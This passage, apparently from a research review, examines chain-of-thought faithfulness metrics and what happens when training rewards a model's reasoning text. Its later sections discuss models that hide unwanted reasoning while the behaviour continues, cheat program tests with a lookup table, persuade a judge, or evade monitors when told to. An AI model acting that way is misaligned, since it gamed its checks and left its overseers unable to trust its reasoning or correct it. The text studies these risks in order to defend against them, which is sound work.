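f(C) = p(A | P, C) − p(A | P, C̃).

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the original chain of thought and 0.3 when dots replace that chain, the filler-token score is 0.6. On the paraphrasing test, a score near zero is best.

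The fifth metric, a graded version of the unlearning test, is the share of a chain's steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The sixth, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the chain, then measures how similar the two patterns are. It served only as a test because it takes a lot of compute.

Transfer from metric i to metric j is the average change

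δ(i, j) = fⱼ(C′) − fⱼ(C),

where C comes from the untrained model and C′ from the model trained on metric i. Sun and colleagues used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. With two forms of training, this makes twelve runs per training metric. The table counts how many of the twelve raised each score:

| Trained on | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
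|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding mistakes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Filler tokens | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Training on the four text-based metrics raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on one of these four raised the score on another less often, in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the scores had changed at random, about 36 of 72 would have risen.

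Gains carry over best between the metrics that are most alike. On LogiQA, the untrained models' early-answering and filler-token scores were almost identical (0.677 and 0.675 for Gemma, 0.707 and 0.705 for Llama). Cutting off the end of the chain did about as much damage as replacing the whole chain with dots, so the two tests were probably measuring the same thing. A gain on both is therefore only slightly better evidence than a gain on one.

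Training on the adding-mistakes metric worsened the paraphrasing score in eight of twelve runs. Sun and colleagues note that a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the text changes, but on the other three tests by changing it. A faithful model should do both, depending on whether the meaning has changed, and training on only one of the two metrics seems to teach only part of this behavior.

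### Is unlearning the better target?

Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning score as the more reliable training target. By their count, gains in this score carried over to the five text-based metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA.

LogiQA has 25 cases instead of 30 because they excluded one run, Llama with supervised fine-tuning, for its exceptionally poor scores on the text-based metrics. They kept the corresponding Llama runs for the other training metrics, although three of those also lowered most of the text-based scores. Of the five missing results, four are losses and one is a gain of 0.0001. Including them, as the table above does, brings the LogiQA count to 24 of 30 and the total for both datasets to 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction.

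Unlearning does better when the comparison covers only the four corruption tests. Training on it raised those scores in 36 of 48 cases (75%), while training on one corruption test raised scores on the others in 67% of cases. But on LogiQA, including the restored run lowers unlearning's average gain on the four tests from 0.017 to 0.010, which is no higher than the gain from training on any of the corruption tests. Given how much slower unlearning is to compute, these results are a weak reason to prefer it.

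The gains from training on each metric were small everywhere. These are the average changes in the unlearning score, with all runs included:

| Trained on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Filler tokens | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Unlearning | 0.048 | 0.033 |

A change of 0.04 means unlearning changes the answer for one more step in every 25. Filler tokens gave about four-fifths of the gain from training on unlearning directly. For comparison, the untrained models' early-answering scores were between 0.03 and 0.12 on OpenBookQA and about 0.7 on LogiQA, so the choice of questions mattered far more than the training.

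Differences between models weren't consistent across datasets either. Llama had the best transfer among the corruption tests on OpenBookQA, at 18 of 24 cases, compared with 14 for Qwen and 13 for Gemma. On LogiQA it had the worst, at 14, compared with 19 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. Gemma on LogiQA accounts for five of the eight failures to transfer to unlearning.

Sun and colleagues give confidence intervals for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, Gemma on LogiQA and Llama on OpenBookQA. In each, 43 of 50 intervals exclude zero, but this includes significant losses as well as gains:

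| | Clear gain | Clear loss | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, LogiQA | 34 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | 37 | 6 | 7 |

All six of Llama's losses are on paraphrasing. Five of Gemma's nine are on unlearning, including a fall of 0.066 after DPO on early answering. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary if Sun and colleagues repeated the training.

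### What a random choice of chains would do

FaithMATE reports no control trained on randomly chosen reasoning chains. This control matters because training a model on its own unselected chains can raise its early-answering score a good deal, as Ley and colleagues found on LogiQA.

Two FaithMATE results also suggest that some of the gain does not depend on which metric is used for training. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the filler-token score by 0.018, while training on early answering, paraphrasing or unlearning raised it by about 0.020. On LogiQA, training on early answering or adding mistakes again raised the filler-token score more than training on that score did.

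On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in all 30 runs, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO, and by as much as 19.8 points for Qwen. It rose even though the selection rule ignores whether an answer is correct. The untrained models may have been making avoidable errors, such as picking an option that their own reasoning had ruled out, and almost any training on their better-organised chains would reduce such errors. On LogiQA, accuracy rose in 17 of 30 runs and the average barely changed.

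DPO gives somewhat better evidence of an effect specific to the metric, because it contrasts the best reasoning chains with the worst. It raised the targeted score in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 for supervised fine-tuning. Its average gain across all metrics was 0.020, compared with 0.013 for fine-tuning. A useful control would be to train with DPO on random pairs of chains.

### What each metric rewarded

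To see what had changed in the text, Sun and colleagues took Qwen's chains for 100 OpenBookQA questions and read those whose scores rose most after DPO. They chose the top 20 for each corruption test, which gave 27 different questions, 15 of them on more than one list.

In most of the 15 shared cases, the reasoning and answer disagreed before training and agreed afterwards. Training made the responses more consistent but not always more accurate, and four of the 15 ended in wrong answers. One question asks which wheel would stop a car soonest. Before training, Qwen reasoned that dry brake pads would be best, then chose the wheel with wet ones. After training, it still chose the wet pads, but now claimed that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 and its filler-token score from 0.21 to 0.65.

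A reader could at least have noticed the contradiction in the first version. The second version explains brakes incorrectly, though it may describe more accurately what led the model to its answer. Neither score shows whether the stated reasoning led to the answer or the model chose the wet pads first and had learned to write a better justification.

The cases found by only one test fit the habits that test could be expected to encourage. In the two cases unique to early answering, the chain originally revealed the answer near the start, and after training it worked through the options first. In the eight unique to adding mistakes, the chains lost repeated explanations and shrank from an average of 899 characters to 730. A planted error is harder to recover from when there is less repetition, so the score rises. On a question about plant growth, it rose from 0.01 to 0.99 while the argument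 stayed much the same. Cutting repetition may make the chain easier to read, but it also removes material that the model could use to catch a mistake.

The 20 questions with the largest gains in the unlearning score were mostly different from those on the other lists, with one to three in common with each. Some of their chains linked the answer more clearly to the fact supplied with the question, while others barely changed. On a question about what a person can see, the score rose by 0.77 although the two chains had almost the same meaning, so most of that change must have come from the model's weights or from chance in the unlearning.

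Since each metric seems to capture something different, Sun and colleagues tried to combine them by adding together the weight changes from two trained models. This had by far the largest effects in the study. For Llama on OpenBookQA:

| Model | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (best near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
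| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The two combined | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The combined model loses more than twice as much confidence as either component when dots replace its reasoning. All 18 combinations across the three models scored worse on paraphrasing than the untrained model, so part of the effect is that the models became more sensitive to any change in the text. But the loss on paraphrasing is small compared with the gains, so this sensitivity can't explain the whole effect.

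Adding two weight changes moves the weights further than either change alone, so doubling a single change might produce a similar result. Testing this would show whether the combination matters. The merging results include no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear whether the merged models are still as accurate.

### Checking the metrics against planted beliefs

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes FaithMATE as a preprint and presents it as a way to examine the reliability of faithfulness metrics. The FaithMATE paper claims only to measure how far the metrics agree when a model trains on them. The metrics could agree without measuring faithfulness at all.

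According to Sun and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank compared text-based faithfulness metrics in 2024 and found that they often gave different results for the same chains of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that such metrics measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which a model could achieve without revealing how it works.

Properly checking a faithfulness metric requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created some by planting false beliefs in a model. They taught one copy that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should say she is not a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy but not for the second.

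A metric passes on a pair if it gives the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. The share of pairs that it passes is its diagnosticity,

D = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(faithful) > f(unfaithful) ],

and a coin flip would score 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
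| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No test beat chance in every case, and none beat it significantly on the multi-step questions. The paraphrasing test did best, with significant results in five of eight cases. The filler-token test scored 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other on the same task. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, didn't give consistently better results.

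Versions of the tests that return only yes or no did far worse, mostly scoring below 0.1. The formula lowers their scores by counting ties as failures, and a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same value. These ties are still a practical reason to use graded metrics in training, because FaithMATE could not rank 40 chains if most of them tied.

The results depend on the model adopting the planted beliefs. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. As a check, they tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for the fact-checking questions but less than half the time for the analogies, so the analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.94, are hard to interpret. The explanations were also short texts constructed for the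 experiment, not reasoning chains the models wrote. Using the models' own explanations gave similar but generally lower scores.

A more basic reason for the poor results is that both explanations in the Rihanna example rule out her being a singer, so a model could use either one to answer no. Cutting or replacing either should therefore have about the same effect, and we shouldn't expect a test of whether the answer depends on the text to give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model's belief. The experiment shows that these tests are poor at detecting whether an explanation is true of the model, which matters for anyone who reads a high score that way, but it doesn't show that they fail to detect dependence.

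### Similar contents and causal effect

CC-SHAP rose in most of the FaithMATE runs, but it measures resemblance, and two computations can resemble each other without one affecting the other. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction inside the network by running each question through a model with and without a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into a small number of active features, to find features that both runs shared at the position of the answer.

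They measured how much the two sets of features overlapped. Then they removed the shared features from the run without reasoning and recorded the fall in the answer's probability,

Δp = p(A) − p(A with the shared features removed).

Removing shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random other features had almost none. But the amount of overlap weakly predicted the size of the effect. A case with above-median overlap was only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect. Removing the features that mattered most for the answer also sometimes removed ideas that the chain of thought had never mentioned.

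This is a different measure from CC-SHAP, but it gives reason to treat a rise in similarity as weak evidence. Because the removal happens in the run without reasoning, Δp tests whether the chain reflects what the model would have used anyway. Like the unlearning test, it doesn't show that the answer depended on the written text.

### Checking the metrics against human labels

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared metrics with the judgements of people. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 chains from four models that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. One of its metrics removes the steps of a chain one at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

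(1/T) Σᵢ | p(A | C) − p(A | C without step i) |.

A higher score should mean a more faithful chain. Angdembay and colleagues measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspect than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 633 chains with all the necessary data, the results were:

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
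|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| A language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |

Step removal did worse than guessing, because the chains that annotators called unfaithful tended to get higher scores. This happened mainly with correct answers, where the average score was 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can solve a problem will work out a missing step itself, so removing the step changes little. A model that is justifying a predetermined answer may have no other way to reach it.

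Whether an answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness better than any metric in the study, as 69% of the unfaithful labels were on incorrect answers. Among incorrect answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance. The language-model judge could still detect some unfaithfulness there, but clearly less well than on correct answers.

How much this counts against step removal depends on what the labels measure. The annotators could read the chains but couldn't see how the model produced them, and Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators probably knew which answers were right. A sound derivation of an easy answer looks faithful to a reader even if the model never needed it. In that case, the low score is correct because the answer didn't depend on the steps, and the labels measure something other than that dependence.

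Comparing scores between questions is risky in training. A developer who kept the highest-scoring chains from a whole dataset, as Ley and colleagues did in one version of their experiment, might select for hard questions and tightly argued rationalizations. FaithMATE avoids differences in difficulty by comparing chains only within the same question, but it still favors chains that the model can't repair.

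Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal on chains with a more objective label. They took algebra questions that a model had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the chains that reached it without mentioning the hint. Step removal scored 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen at distinguishing these chains from ordinary correct ones. This confirms the reversal less strongly than it seems to, because the ordinary chains all came from questions the model could solve without a hint, where a low score is expected.

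The same data offer some evidence on whether planted hints are a good substitute for unfaithfulness in general, which matters for BCT, VFT and CST. Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise hint-driven chains from a model's internal activations, then applied them to the human-labelled chains with incorrect answers. The average AUROC across layers was 0.62 for Llama, a small but statistically significant transfer, and 0.48 for Qwen. When the hints came from logic questions instead of maths, only Qwen's probes transferred.

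They also tried a cleaner way of producing unfaithful chains, by telling a model the answer and asking it to write a justification. Probes could recognise these chains in all seven models tested, but they failed to transfer to the human-labelled chains, averaging 0.43 for Llama on incorrect answers. Planted hints are therefore a closer match than staged justifications to the unfaithfulness that people notice, though only for some combinations of model and question.

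## What can go wrong when the reasoning text is rewarded

Several of the methods described so far score the reasoning text and train the model towards higher scores. Some researchers think reasoning should never affect a reward. A chain of thought is useful for monitoring partly because training has not rewarded the model for making it look good. Once the text is scored, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and otherwise behave as before. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising unwanted reasoning can remove it from the text while the unwanted behaviour continues.

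Rewarding reasoning may still be worthwhile, because the reward can depend on what the model does instead of how its text looks. In Hase and Potts' method, for example, a chain of reasoning passes only if it helps a reader predict the model's actual answer to another question, so reassuring text fails if it leads to a wrong prediction.

### What the model gains by staying silent

In this invented example, a model has to repair a program. It can attempt an honest repair, which passes the tests 30% of the time, or write a lookup table, which always passes. Passing earns a reward of 1. The developer then adds either a penalty of 0.5 for reasoning that mentions the lookup table or a bonus of 0.5 for reasoning that accurately describes the program. In the last column, the developer keeps the penalty and adds hidden tests that the lookup table fails.

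| What the model does | Penalty for mentioning the table | Bonus for an accurate description | Penalty, with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs honestly and says so | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Uses the table and says so | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Uses the table without saying so | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, the model gets the most reward by using the table and not mentioning it. With the bonus, it gets the most reward by cheating openly, which helps a monitor but still leaves the user with a bad program. Hidden tests make the honest repair the best choice, even without the penalty.

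The developer has to know whether the program contains a table before awarding the bonus, and a developer who knows that could simply refuse to reward the table. Accurate accounts are most valuable when nobody can check the behaviour, but in those cases nobody can tell which accounts deserve the bonus. Hase and Potts get around this by planting the hints themselves, hoping that a model trained on cases they can check will also be open about cases they can't. Their gains carried over to new hints but not to general questions.

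A language model that judges whether the reasoning fits the behaviour can also make mistakes, so the model in training can earn the reward by persuading the judge, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover did.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict which rewards on reasoning are dangerous. They split the total reward into two parts,

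R = R_output(A) + R_text(C),

where A is the answer or action and C the chain of thought, and sort the pair into one of three classes:

- Aligned: the reasoning that leads to a high output reward also earns a high text reward.
- Orthogonal: the model can earn the text reward without changing the reasoning that earns the output reward.
- Conflicting: the reasoning that leads to the highest output reward loses text reward.

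One group of researchers predicts that conflicting rewards will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, orthogonal rewards will make little difference, and aligned rewards will make it easier to monitor. They classified a set of training environments this way before training models in them, and monitorability fell where the rewards conflicted.

The class depends on both the reasoning reward and the output reward. The penalty in the table above conflicts with the output reward when the lookup table passes the tests, but the two are aligned when hidden tests catch it. A rule against grading any reasoning forbids the penalty in both cases, whereas this framework permits it in the second. But the developer has to know which behaviour the output reward favours, and reward hacking is usually a problem because the developer has misjudged this.

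The next table uses the framework to classify rewards from earlier sections. These classifications are inferences from the framework, not findings by Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Reward on the text | Likely class | Results that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian bottleneck: the chain leads a reader to the correct answer | Aligned | Unrelated models could use the chains too |
| CST: the chain predicts the model's other answers | Aligned for planted hints | Monitors caught many more hint-driven answers |
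| CRoS: scrambling the steps makes the answer less probable | Aligned on step-by-step puzzles, orthogonal on questions that only collect facts | Acknowledgement of hints rose from 20% to 34% |
| Adding mistakes: a planted error changes the answer | Conflicting, because checking for errors helps accuracy | Fewer chains contained words such as "wait" |
| Ferreira and colleagues' ordinary reward model | Conflicting when forbidden information improves the answer | Disclosure fell from 2.7% to 1.7% |
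| Anwar and colleagues' monitor reward | Conflicting when cheating pays | The monitor became less accurate |

ReMUL's matching reward interfered with the reward for correct answers, making accuracy harder to achieve. But it didn't penalise anything a monitor needed to read, and the model disclosed hints more often. A loss of accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that two rewards conflict in a way that makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

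BCT and VFT train on supervised examples and don't reward the reasoning text, so their effect depends on the reward used in later training. Training with Turpin and colleagues' flawed reward made VFT models admit more often to using hints, but it undid the resistance to hints that BCT models had learned.

Anwar and colleagues also found misleading reasoning on maths and theorem translation when the reward didn't depend on the monitor. Because R_text was zero in that case, a classification of text rewards can't explain the result, and removing every grader of reasoning wouldn't have prevented it.

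### What developers say they do

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under OpenAI's early guidelines for this documentation, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Taken literally, the guidelines would rule out reward terms such as SR, whose verifier reads the chain, but would allow supervised training on edited reasoning, because they cover only reinforcement learning.

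Keeping reasoning away from graders has proved difficult. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, described three cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Reasoning in Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic disclosed the errors itself, and Redwood Research notes that the company's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought.

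The larger error should have been easy to catch. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A more thorough check is to change only the reasoning in many transcripts and see whether the reward changes.

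The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect when reasoning was being graded, and found that some of its own graders had also been given the reasoning.

### How much grading is too much?

OpenAI concluded that this exposure probably did little harm. Its staff shared a draft of their investigation with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* but explained why the question is hard to settle.

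OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, graders that saw the reasoning gave about the same rewards as graders that didn't. Second, its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score.

The first comparison can't detect a small effect. OpenAI found that the two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. If those two disagree 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, so the reasoning could have changed the reward in up to

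0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00015

of them. This is a tiny share of a very large run. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 billion of them would have been affected. That could exceed the training in almost all the published experiments on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

The second piece of evidence could miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. A monitor would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do damage, because the model would still reason about its actions. The main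 loss would be early evidence that the model had the goal.

OpenAI reasonably replied with experiments on how much graded reasoning it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one used more affected samples than the training of any released model. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions might change faster or slower under training, and testing that would take an experiment designed for it. Overall, Redwood says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

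### Monitorability can fall without graded reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. At the time of the paper, reinforcement learning at frontier scale did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

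Another encouraging result came in early 2026, when researchers from several universities and OpenAI tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Across more than 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers cut them more than tenfold. A model that can't control its reasoning on request should also find it hard to write misleading reasoning deliberately.

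GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed both trends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. It reports lower scores at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

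OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The evasion results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought, though it also calls preserving it a core goal.

Astra is not proof that rewarding reasoning is harmful, because the overview doesn't attribute the fall to graded reasoning and there are other possible causes. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal states through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The experts Fortune describes were mainly worried about the precedent, since other developers might take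 the technique further. TNW (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for some of the alarm.

Rewards on the answer can change the reasoning too. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may also leave it out of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and output. On this view, the accidental grading mattered less than ordinary rewards on the models' output. Models can also inherit the problem from examples that earlier models wrote. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping reasoning away from graders.

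Measuring the outcome would cover all these causes. OpenAI has released code and data for its monitorability tests so that other developers can report the same measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, examine whether training encouraged its models to subvert oversight and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and publishing two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to have confidential information redacted.

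Measuring monitorability doesn't remove the need to be careful about what is rewarded. If a developer repeatedly picks the checkpoints or training recipes with the best monitorability scores, the developer is optimizing for those scores too, and they could still fail to detect a narrow change of the kind Redwood Research describes.

### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

Jia and colleagues' training methods change the update instead of the reward. No grader reads the reasoning, so the model can't increase its reward by writing text that a grader would score highly. The methods would therefore comply with a rule against showing reasoning to graders, and they may make answers depend more on the reasoning than an outcome reward alone does.

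The model still learns to cheat if the output reward favours cheating, and CoT Gradient might even make it more likely that rewarding the answer changes the reasoning text. Suppose a grader reads only the final answer and marks down anything that sounds suspicious. CoT Gradient lets the model learn only through the reasoning tokens, so the model has to adjust the computation there to produce a more acceptable answer, and that could also change what the reasoning says. Jia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and passed tests, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

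The evidence is modest in scale, since the largest model had 12 billion parameters and was used only for code repair. CoT Gradient is the most plausible candidate for a much larger run because the attention masks were already impractical for long responses. A useful trial would train two copies of a large model with the same answer-only grader, one with CoT Gradient and one without, then compare their monitorability and how much their answers change when someone edits the reasoning.
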